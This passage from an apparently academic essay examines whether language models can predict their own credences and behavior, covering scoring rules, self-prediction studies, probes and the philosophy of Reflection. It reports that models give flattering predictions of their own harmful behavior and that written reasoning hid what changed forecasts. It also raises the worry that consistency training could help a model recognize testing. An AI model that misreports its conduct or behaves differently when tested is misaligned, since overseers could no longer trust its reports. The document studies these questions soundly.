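Let p be a model's present credence in a claim, q its prediction of its mean later credence, and a the actual mean of its later credences. Then

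p − a = (p − q) + (q − a)

The left side is the drift with its sign reversed. On the right, p − q is the departure from the expected-posterior constraint, and q − a is the error in the self-prediction.

Suppose p is 0.60, q is 0.60 and a is 0.72. The credence rises by 12 percentage points, but p − q is zero, so the model's present numbers are coherent. The whole gap comes from q − a, which is −0.12, because the model incorrectly predicted that its credence would stay at 60% on average. He et al. compared only earlier and later credences, so they could not distinguish this prediction error from incoherence.

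If q had been 0.72, the self-prediction would have been perfect and the whole gap between p and a would have been incoherence. Such incoherence isn't always a mistake, because a model that expects to update badly has good reason not to adopt its later credence now. The two gaps can also cancel. If p is 0.60, q is 0.48 and a is 0.60, a drift study would show no change, although the model violates the constraint and mispredicts its later credence by 12 points.

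The researcher should measure all three quantities in the same way and in separate contexts, so that the model can't copy p when it gives q. The question should ask for the average credence the model expects to state, because a model asked what it will "probably" say may give the most likely value instead. Random measurement errors average out of the differences between the quantities, but they bias the slopes used in drift studies. The actual mean, a, is harder to get because real news about a claim arrives only once. It has to be averaged over many claims, or over evidence that the researcher generates repeatedly, such as coin flips.

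A gap between q and a may also reflect a mistake about the world. Suppose the model in the first case thought good and bad news were equally likely, and expected to state 80% after good news and 40% after bad, which gives its q of 0.60. The news was actually good 70% of the time, and the model stated 84% after good news and 44% after bad, for an average of 0.72. The average would have been 0.64 if the news had been evenly split, so the model misjudged its own responses by 4 points, and the other 8 points came from misjudging the news. To separate the two errors, the researcher has to ask the model to predict its later credence under each kind of news and to give the probability of each kind.

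No study found so far elicits q for a credence, though one may exist. The closest is *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026). Kale trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a network's internal activations, to estimate whether an answer was correct using activations from after the answer. Kale then trained a second predictor to match the probe's estimates using only activations from before the answer. This predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer. But the model under study never made the forecast itself, and the target was the probe's estimate rather than a credence the model stated. Naphade and colleagues did ask the model itself for a prediction, but about a later choice rather than a credence.

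### Ruling out easier explanations

A model may score well at self-prediction by using knowledge that anyone could have. The simplest check is to compare its score with the base rate. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, so always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time. They count a model as failing if it can't do better than always predicting the most common answer. For predicted probabilities, the equivalent benchmark is to predict the model's average probability every time. If a model answers A 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the other half, always predicting 70% gives an average excess error of 0.04, and the model's own predictions have to do better than that.

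A stricter test uses an outside predictor trained on the same behavior. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. They took GPT-4o's examples from the fine-tuned Llama, because fine-tuning had slightly changed its behavior. If Llama had relied only on its training examples, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama about as well as Llama predicted itself. They also had Llama predict GPT-4o, because GPT-4o might have been worse at the task.

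If the outside predictor does worse, that is evidence of privileged access but not proof, because a better predictor might still derive the answer from the data, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. As another check, they train the model further to change its behavior, without giving it examples of correct self-predictions for the new behavior, and see whether its predictions follow the change. Naphade and colleagues compare a model's self-predictions with predictions by other models that were not trained on its behavior. This is a weaker control, since the model may know things about itself from training data that the others never saw.

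Models also resemble one another, and if nearly all of them would give the same answer, predicting it requires no knowledge of any particular model. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models' answers varied. Among the ethical dilemmas, they kept only those on which three judge models disagreed enough.

Predictions of correctness need a control for question difficulty. If a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and predicts those rates, anyone who could tell the easy questions from the hard ones could have made the same predictions. To control for difficulty, a researcher can give the questions to several other models, group the questions by how many of those models answer correctly, and check whether the predictions still separate the original model's successes from its failures within each group.

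### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a model predicts its answer and then answers in the same conversation. Without the prediction, it would choose A half the time. But once the conversation contains "I will answer A", it answers A every time, so a prediction of 100% gets a perfect Brier score. This requires no self-knowledge, and predicting B might have worked just as well.

Separate contexts remove this route, but a prediction can still affect behavior if the model later reads it in a saved note or a user acts on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyze proper scoring rules in such cases in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If g(r) is the probability of A after the model reports r, a report is honest when g(r) = r, which they call a fixed point. They prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest report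 can have a better expected score even when exactly one honest report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, excluding reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

For example, let g(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r. The only honest report is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the model reports 100%, the probability of A becomes 80%. The report is then 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to the expected score, but the part due to the answer's randomness falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The total is 0.20, so the false report scores better. The distortion shrinks when reports have less influence on the answer. With g(r) = 0.48 + 0.2r, the honest report is still 60%, but the best-scoring report is about 63%, which makes the probability of A about 61%.

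Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper rules keep the best-scoring report as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly reports affect outcomes. But these rules must penalize errors near some probabilities vastly more than equal errors near others. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this, and when reports have only a small influence on outcomes, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Chan's earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), showed that proper scores can reward manipulation in yes-or-no predictions and proposed a simple class of rules to prevent it in a model that includes audits.

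As one remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss holding the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the report. In the earlier example, the false report of 100% gave A a probability of 80%, so the next report is 80%. That report makes the probability 70%, and the reports continue through 70% and 65% toward the honest 60%. Boeken and colleagues instead score only the estimated excess penalty, leaving out the randomness that the model can reduce. The penalty is then 0.04 for reporting 100% and zero for reporting 60%. Their result requires that an honest report exists, and the researcher must sample the answer at least twice after the same report.

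A researcher can also ask for predictions conditional on whatever the report would influence, such as the action a user takes. But scoring only the prediction for the action taken can reward the model for misreporting. Suppose a user will take whichever of two actions the model rates more likely to succeed, and their true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest reports lead to the 50% action and an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the model reports 20% for that action, the user takes the other one, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better) because that action's outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes having two or more predictors compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then benefits all of them equally, so none gains by causing it.

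These remedies make predictions accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't show self-knowledge. A model that predicts A and then always says A has reported honestly, with zero excess error. To test self-knowledge, a researcher has to compare the prediction with what the model does when it hasn't seen the prediction.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Eliciting the prediction and the behavior in separate contexts doesn't keep them independent during training, because the same weights produce both. Rewarding agreement between them may improve the self-predictions or make the behavior more predictable.

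In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train models for agreement between their outputs, which they call self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each output separately. They propose also scoring how well several outputs agree, such as a model's description of its behavior and the behavior itself. For calibration, the model first states its chance of answering a question correctly. The developer then samples several answers, grades them against an answer key, and uses a proper scoring rule to compare the stated chance with the share of correct answers.

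Training can make a model's description of itself match its behavior by changing the description, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the behavior, which they call self-alignment. Self-alignment can be useful, for example if a model describes itself as honest and training makes it more honest. But a better match after self-alignment is not evidence that the model knew how it behaved before training.

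A consistency score on its own is also easy to satisfy. A model that gives a wrong answer to every question and predicts a 0% chance of success has a perfect Brier score. A model that states 50% for every claim, and predicts that it always will, has p = q = a and passes the test of the expected-posterior constraint. Pres and colleagues call such solutions "degenerate fixed points" and give the example of a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest training for consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterward while limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior. In the simplest version, the developer maximizes

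ordinary objective + λ × consistency

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

They also discuss the worry that, if the training succeeds, strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when someone is testing it. They reply that a model that reliably describes its own behavior should be easier to oversee. That depends on whether the descriptions also hold in situations the training didn't cover.

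An ordinary objective may not prevent milder forms of collapse. The model that answers A 70% of the time and predicts 90% would improve its Brier score by 0.04 if it predicted 70% instead. If it kept predicting 90% but answered A 95% of the time, its score would improve by 0.20, from 0.25 to 0.05. On questions with no single right answer, the ordinary objective might not penalize this loss of variety at all. Scoring the estimated excess weakens the incentive to change the answers but doesn't remove it, because moving them toward the prediction still reduces the excess. The developer therefore needs to record how varied the answers were before training, and check whether the predictions improved or the answers just became easier to predict.

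## What models can and cannot predict about themselves

Researchers have most often asked models to predict whether their own answers are correct, because an answer key makes these predictions easy to score. An early and influential example is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, and found that larger models did this fairly well. They also trained models to estimate their chance of getting a question right before proposing any answer. These estimates partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated there.

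### Success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. They turned off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before stating their confidence. Every model overestimated its success rate.

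Most models still tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Halving every forecast leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a model can be badly calibrated and still score well. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

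Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it didn't. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

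By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All of these models remained overconfident.

The models that learned became more selective, which let them use their existing ability to tell which tasks they could solve. That ability didn't improve much. Suppose a model gains $1 for each accepted contract it fulfills and loses $1 for each one it doesn't. It accepts 60% of the contracts it can fulfill and 40% of those it can't. If there are equal numbers of each, it earns an average of 0.5 × $1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × $1 × 0.4 = $0.10 per contract offered. If it accepted every contract, it would earn nothing on average.

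The models chose roughly as a somewhat risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would, given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the stated probabilities are related to how the models act. But each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same conversation, so it may have made one fit the other.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident on average as they worked, and their confidence rose faster on problems they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail. They were overconfident to begin with, so the average rise made them more overconfident overall. Only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than non-reasoning models.

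A model can predict its own accuracy without much self-knowledge, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how accurately models answered questions in different subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. They estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the individual model. A model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models, but at only 0.43 with its own predictions, which it made after seeing the exact questions. A model might know more about itself on individual questions, which the subject averages don't show.

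Researchers can also test what a model knows about its own correctness without asking it to state probabilities. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman used a game in which a model either answers a question itself or delegates it to a teammate. The model does best by delegating the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman found that recent models have some ability to do this, though it is coarse and depends on context. As with stated forecasts, researchers need to control for the difficulty of the questions.

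### Predicting one's own answers

Knowing how hard a question is lets an outsider predict whether a model will answer it correctly, but not what the second letter of its answer will be. Binder and colleagues found that, before special training, models predicted properties like the second letter of their own answers about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its self-prediction accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it hadn't trained on. After the same kind of training, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior did.

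Two further results are more relevant to credences. The self-trained models' predicted probabilities matched how often each property occurred more closely than the outside predictors' did. And when further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match. Both results suggest that a trained model can report something about its own output probabilities. But these are probabilities of wording or of a choice, and they don't necessarily measure confidence that a claim is true.

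The ability was also narrow. Even after training, GPT-4o couldn't beat the most common guess when predicting the third word of its answer. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that the advantage over outside predictors shows privileged access. GPT-4o and Llama had different training, so GPT-4o might find Llama's behavior hard to learn even if Llama has no special access to it. A fairer comparison would use an outside predictor nearly identical to the model, so they included versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They did no fine-tuning because they wanted to know whether models can introspect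 without it.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they measured the probability a model assigned to each sentence, and separately asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers tested 21 open models and analyzed the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to test this. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this trend predicted.

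This test could have missed a small amount of self-knowledge. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.5 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. If the answers depend only on the model's own probabilities and random noise, they will correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The researcher then has to detect a difference of just 0.025, even though the model is relying entirely on privileged access.

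The two studies are compatible. Binder's models also did poorly before they were trained to report a property of the answer they would give. Song's models had no such training, and they were asked about grammar rather than a sentence's probability. A model might judge grammar from what it has read about grammar while its network assigns probabilities in some other way. Song and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, because the models' answers and probabilities agreed only weakly even though both were usually right.

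The results of Naphade and colleagues conflict more with this, because they also used no fine-tuning but did report privileged access. Across four tasks and about ten models, they found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage. But the advantage might have disappeared if the other models had been trained to predict the target model, as in Binder's study, or had been very similar to it, as in Song's.

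The most interesting result is for GPT-5.2 on the ethical dilemmas. Its forecasts of the probabilities it would give after reasoning were much closer to the ones it then gave than its immediate answers were.

The scoring could account for some of the improvement. Naphade and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes probabilities that are too extreme. For example, if the model gives 95% immediately and 70% after reasoning, the divergence is 0.32. A prediction of 50% would have a divergence of only 0.08, even though someone who knew nothing about the dilemma or the model would predict the same. If asking for a prediction just makes GPT-5.2 give less extreme probabilities, its score may improve without any self-knowledge.

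Asking for a prediction might also improve the model's quick judgment of the dilemma. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention over more of the text. They estimate that this accounts for 24% of the change in the model's preference between the options in the case they examined, and conjecture that it leads the model to analyze the dilemma more broadly. If so, the model may be thinking better about the dilemma rather than predicting its own later answer. As a control, researchers could ask for a careful immediate judgment without mentioning the model's future answer.

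### Replacing "you" with "an AI agent"

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often nine models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. They used nine evaluations, each with many conditions, and then asked the models to predict these rates. In some prompts they asked about the model itself, and in others they removed the reference to it and asked about "capable AI agents in general". They ran three recent large models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning.

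The average correlations between predicted and measured rates were as follows:

| Information in the prompt | Model's answer about itself | Model's answer about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact evaluation questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Averaging several models' answers gives the last column an advantage because it cancels some of their individual errors. The middle column has no such advantage, since it comes from one model answering the same question about a different subject. Each model's predictions from the exact questions also correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25 on average) as with its own (0.27).

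Showing models a record of their own past behavior raised the correlation to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 from the same records. Models also predicted their own behavior no better from their own record than from another model's.

Saying "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to a user's objections 0% of the time in every subject. The researchers scored constant predictions like this as zero because they don't distinguish one subject from another.

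On tests of whether agents break policies they are supposed to follow, as much as 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. But even the best-informed predictions on these tests were based on only the start of a long interaction, so a model could predict poorly because the interaction was hard to foresee. On the MMLU subjects, models saw the questions in full, but there was almost nothing specific to each model to predict. The most informative results therefore come from the single-question tests on which models differed.

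On two of those tests, a model's predictions still correlated with its own behavior after allowing for how other models behaved. The correlation was 0.15 on the test of how decisions varied with people's demographic characteristics and 0.21 on the test of giving in to objections. This could be slight self-knowledge, or it could be a general understanding of the questions that the other models' behavior didn't reflect.

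On four text-only tests, the large models predicted their own behavior from a description of the situation about as well as the smaller models did. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior was only 0.02 higher for the large models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When reasoning helped a model predict its own behavior, it also helped it predict the behavior of other models.

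Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to predict their recorded behavior, but the training changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the models before training. The ability also didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of tests. Binder's models, by contrast, still predicted their own behavior well after it had been changed.

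The difference may come from what the models had to predict. Binder and colleagues asked about one answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network represents a property of that answer while it processes the prompt, so training can teach the model to report that property. No single run represents a rate over hundreds of situations. If they are right, a model should learn to report its credence in a particular claim more easily than how often its 70% claims are true. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and doing so would require training the same model on both targets.

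### Confidence in the activations

A model's activations may also contain information about its correctness that doesn't appear in the probability it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) looks for this information in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to answer questions about future news events. The model gives a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe, like Kale's, to predict from the activations whether an answer would turn out correct.

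The probe's calibration error on new questions was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of around 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated around 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

The probe and the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe's result doesn't show that the model had information missing from its stated probabilities. Those probabilities were on the wrong scale, which a developer could correct with Roush's rule by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. Both this correction and training the probe require a record of past outcomes.

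GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers left unchanged, provides better evidence of hidden information. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. Rescaling can't close this gap, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. The probe kept its advantage when the researchers removed responses in which the model had written a probability in its reasoning. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, but its advantage in ranking could have been due to chance once the researchers removed responses whose reasoning revealed the answer.

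The probe did not perform better in every comparison. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a method designed to calibrate its stated confidence. On harder competition problems, rescaling that stated confidence gave a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, though the probe still ranked the answers better.

The researchers fitted the probe to outcomes, so its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness. It doesn't show that the model uses this information as its confidence, so the probe's output may not be the model's real credence. Sarfati and colleagues also added misleading news articles to the forecaster's prompts or removed real ones, and the probe's output and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time. This suggests that the two measures are related, but the altered prompt could have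 changed each of them separately.

The written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what had changed the forecast. In 460 cases, removing one article changed the stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs on the same prompt, so someone reading it would not have known that the article mattered.

The researchers also found that a larger version of the forecaster stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. The two sets of confidences had a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions on the main test, with no systematic shift between them. Such a model could forecast its confidence after reasoning well by repeating its present confidence, even if it knew nothing about how it reasons. A test of self-prediction would have to show that the model can do better than this.

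### An apparent success from a constant answer

Researchers can also deliberately change a model's activations and test whether its answers reflect the change. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations in eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether its computation had changed. No model's answers reliably distinguished these runs from matched control runs, in which nothing was altered. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance level.

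A probe could still detect the alteration, with 96% accuracy in one of those models and 75% in the other. After Ferrara trained a version of the first model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report such changes, it answered correctly in all 200 test runs. The untrained models' failure was therefore not due to missing information. The failure may also not extend to larger models, since Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that some large models could occasionally detect and name a concept he had injected into their activations.

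In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no change" in all 190 scored runs, so it was right in all 96 control runs and wrong in all 94 altered ones. Each model also stated its confidence in its answer, and Qwen's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Normally this would mean that the model had some idea when it was right, but here the AUROC only measured whether its confidence differed between control and altered runs.

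The model's stated confidence averaged 86% in the control runs and 62% in the altered ones. The alteration affected its confidence but not its answer. Disturbing the activations could simply make the model state lower numbers, without it detecting the alteration. The model was still badly miscalibrated in the altered runs, where it was always wrong but averaged 62% confidence.

Unusable replies caused another false success. The smallest Qwen model gave usable replies in both runs of only ten pairs, and in those it showed no ability to detect the alteration. When Ferrara counted each unusable reply as no evidence of a change, the model appeared to detect the alteration well, but almost entirely because the altered and control runs produced unusable replies at different rates.

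Constant answers can also mislead in forecasting. Suppose a model answers "No" to every question about whether some event will happen, so it is right exactly when the event doesn't happen. If its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, this may show only that it can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Knowing the question and knowing one's own credence

A model can forecast its own correctness by making a judgment only about the world, even when its answers vary. If it assigns a 35% probability to British growth above 0.6% and answers "No", its chance of being right is 65% by its own estimate. It can work this out without representing its own credence of 35%. Good results on predicting correctness, including Kadavath's and those of the forecasting probes, are therefore weak evidence that models know their own credences.

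Asking a model directly for its present credence doesn't settle whether it can predict itself either. A model asked "What probability would you give to growth above 0.6%?" can consider the British economy and answer 35%. The answer will match its credence, but this is as trivial as predicting its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" by answering the question.

The question becomes harder when the model must predict a different measurement of its confidence. The imaginary model in the growth example stated 35% but answered "Yes" in only 4 of 100 runs. Suppose a researcher asks it how often it would answer "Yes". If it replies 35%, it has given its view of the economy instead of predicting its behavior. If it replies 4%, it has predicted correctly, but another model could make the same prediction by knowing that models usually pick the more likely option.

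A researcher could rule this out by testing two similar models on claims where they differ. Suppose the first answers "Yes" to one claim in 10% of runs and the second in 60%, while on other claims the first answers "Yes" more often. Both models train on the same examples of the behavior they will predict, and then each predicts its own frequency and the other's. A model that relies only on the question, or only on how models usually behave, will predict its own frequencies no better than the other model predicts them.

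Binder's experiments come closest to this test, and they support the view that models have privileged access to their own short answers after training. They don't show that a model knows its credence in a claim, and Song's comparison of nearly identical models gives a reason to doubt that models without that training have even limited access to their own probabilities. To predict its credence after new evidence, a model would also have to predict how it will respond to that evidence. GPT-5.2's predictions about ethical dilemmas are the nearest example, but they concern a choice of action rather than a credence, and they involve no new evidence. Hedging could also explain at least part of their accuracy.

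## Being uncertain about one's own credences

Most derivations of Reflection assume that an agent knows its own credences. The experiments on self-prediction give little reason to think that language models know theirs. An agent without this knowledge can still be coherent, but it can't satisfy Reflection. Even if it has made no mistake, its credences may drift in a direction it could have foreseen.

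Philosophers call an agent's credences modest if the agent has credence t in some claim but is less than certain that its credence in that claim is t. Modesty is different from doubting one's long-run calibration.

### A model with two worlds

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, illustrate modesty with a model that has only two possible worlds, a and b. The agent's credences depend on which world it is in:

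| | Credence in a | Credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| If a is the actual world | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If b is the actual world | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent knows this table but doesn't know which world is actual, so it doesn't know whether its credence in a is 0.7 or 0.4. P_a and P_b stand for the two rows of the table, which are fixed lists of numbers. P stands for the agent's credences, whatever they are. It is like the phrase "tomorrow's temperature", which refers to a number even if nobody knows it yet.

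Suppose a is actual. The agent's credence in a is 0.7, so it gives probability 0.7 to its credence in a being 0.7, and probability 0.3 to its being 0.4. The credence it expects to have in a is therefore

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

It has a credence of 0.7 and expects to find that it has 0.61. In world b it has 0.4 and expects 0.52.

Uncertainty about one's own credences can be understood in two ways. On the literal reading, the agent can't observe its own credences accurately, which may well be the situation of a language model. On the other reading, which Dorst and colleagues use for their example, P is the set of credences that the agent's evidence supports. Someone may know that she is 70% confident and still wonder whether her evidence supports only 40%. Both readings use the same mathematics, but they differ in what the agent can learn by observing itself.

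Dorst, in *Evidence*, uses a case of disagreement to explain why a reasonable agent would be modest in the second sense. You and an equally able colleague look at two spoons of nearly the same length. You are 70% confident that the top one is longer, and then you learn that she is less confident. If you were certain that 70% was the right response to what you both saw, you would learn from her answer only that she had misjudged it, and you could ignore her. Dorst thinks you shouldn't ignore her, and concludes that you shouldn't have been certain. Some philosophers disagree, holding that someone who has responded correctly to the evidence may keep their original credence.

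### Why Reflection is impossible here

Let π be the credences of someone who defers to P. This could be the same agent at an earlier time. In the version that supposes all of the later credences at once, which Spohn prefers, Reflection requires that for every claim A and every set of credences ρ that P might turn out to be,

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

Suppose ρ is modest, and π gives some positive probability to P being ρ. Let A be the claim that P = ρ. The left side of Reflection, π(A | P = ρ), is 1, because every claim is certain on the supposition that it is true. The right side, ρ(A), is ρ's own probability that P = ρ, which is below 1 because ρ is modest. The two sides can't be equal, so nobody can satisfy Reflection toward credences that she thinks might be modest.

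The version of Reflection for single claims also fails in the two-world model. The agent's credence in a is 0.7 only in world a, so if we suppose that it is 0.7, a is certain, whereas Reflection would require a credence of 0.7.

The expected-posterior constraint can survive all this. Let x be someone's present credence in a, and let P be the credences she will have later. Her present credence equals her expected later credence if

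x = 0.7x + 0.4(1 − x)

which gives x = 4/7, or about 0.571. Someone who starts there expects no change on average, yet she violates Reflection, because on the supposition that her later credence will be 0.7 she is certain of a.

Samet (1996), in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards*, calls a prior invariant if it equals its own expectation of the later credences, which is the average condition, and Bayesian if it satisfies a form of Reflection. He proves that a prior is Bayesian if and only if it is invariant and gives probability 1 to the agent knowing its own later credences.

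Samet also points out that the table of credences can be read as a table of chances for something that moves between the worlds. From a it stays with probability 0.7, and from b it moves to a with probability 0.4. In the long run it spends 4/7 of its time in a, which is the invariant prior for a. Every finite table has at least one such prior, however bad its credences are. In Samet's own example, the agent gives probability 1/3 to whichever of two states is actual, so it always leans toward the false one, yet a prior of 1/2 exactly matches its expected later credence.

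That is the position of an earlier self, or an outsider, looking at P. A modest agent's credences can't match its expectation of them in every world, and in the two-world model they never do. In a world where the agent's credence has its lowest possible value, and the agent leaves higher values open, its expected credence must be above its actual one.

*Be modest* (Dorst, 2021) shows that even a much weaker demand rules out modesty. The demand is that nobody should have a credence that she thinks might be too low but couldn't be too high, or the reverse. Dorst proves that if this demand holds for an agent and she is certain that it does, she must also be certain that the right credences include certainty about which credences are right. He would rather give up the demand. A modest agent will then sometimes have to say something like "I'm 70% confident, which may be too high but can't be too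 low", and keep the 70%.

### New Reflection and the expert who is always wrong

Reflection goes wrong because the supposition contains information that the later credences lack. To suppose that P is P_a is to suppose that a is actual, and P_a itself is only 70% sure of that. Adam Elga's repair, in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), is to give the later credences the same information before deferring to them:

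π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

This principle, called New Reflection, removes the conflict in the two-world model because both sides are 1 when A is world a and ρ is P_a. Ned Hall and David Lewis had proposed a similar repair in 1994 for deference to objective chances.

The clock in Elga's title has no markings and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. Suppose Chloe glances at it when the hand is at minute 20. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that the hand is at 20, and 0.3 each for 19 and 21. If the hand were at 21, her evidence would support 0.4 for 21, and 0.3 each for 20 and 22. She knows this pattern, but because she can't tell exactly where the hand is, she can't tell exactly what her evidence supports. If an oracle told her that her evidence supports 0.4 for minute 20, she could work out that the hand is at 20. Under New Reflection, she should then be certain that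 it is at 20, while under the old principle she should stay at 0.4.

In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) argues that the clock is not a problem for the old principle, because an ideal agent makes only random errors, never systematic ones. McCutcheon adds that Elga and Christensen, who also used the clock, overlook this.

The more damaging objection is that New Reflection permits far too much. Consider a version of the two-world model in which the agent's present credence in each world is one half, but its later credence in the actual world is always 0.2. In a it will give 0.2 to a, and in b it will give 0.2 to b. New Reflection holds, because conditioning the later credences on the fact that they are the agent's later credences makes them certain of the right world. The present credence in a also equals the expected later credence, since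 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Yet the later credences always favor the wrong world. Someone who used them to choose between an even $1 bet on a and one on b would lose $1 every time. Their Brier score for a is 0.8² = 0.64 in both worlds, compared with 0.25 for staying at one half.

New Reflection does not rule this case out because it constrains only what the later credences would be with extra information, and barely constrains the credences the agent will actually have and act on. Dorst and colleagues grant that separate reasons may make such a case impossible for some experts, such as objective chances, but they think a theory of deference should rule it out by itself.

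Chloe's clock has the same defect in a milder form. When the hand is at 20, her evidence supports a credence of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 that it is at an odd minute. When it is at 21, her evidence supports only 0.4. The supported credence is therefore higher when the claim is false, and she can know this in advance. Anyone who accepts these numbers must also accept that good evidence can be systematically misleading about some claims. This particular problem would go away if the evidence supported a credence of at least 0.5 in the true minute.

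### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues put a different condition between Reflection, which is too strong, and New Reflection, which is too weak. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on which world is actual, such as the payoff of a bet. Write E(X) for the other's estimate of X, whatever it is, and E_π(X) for one's own. Total Trust requires that for every X and every number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

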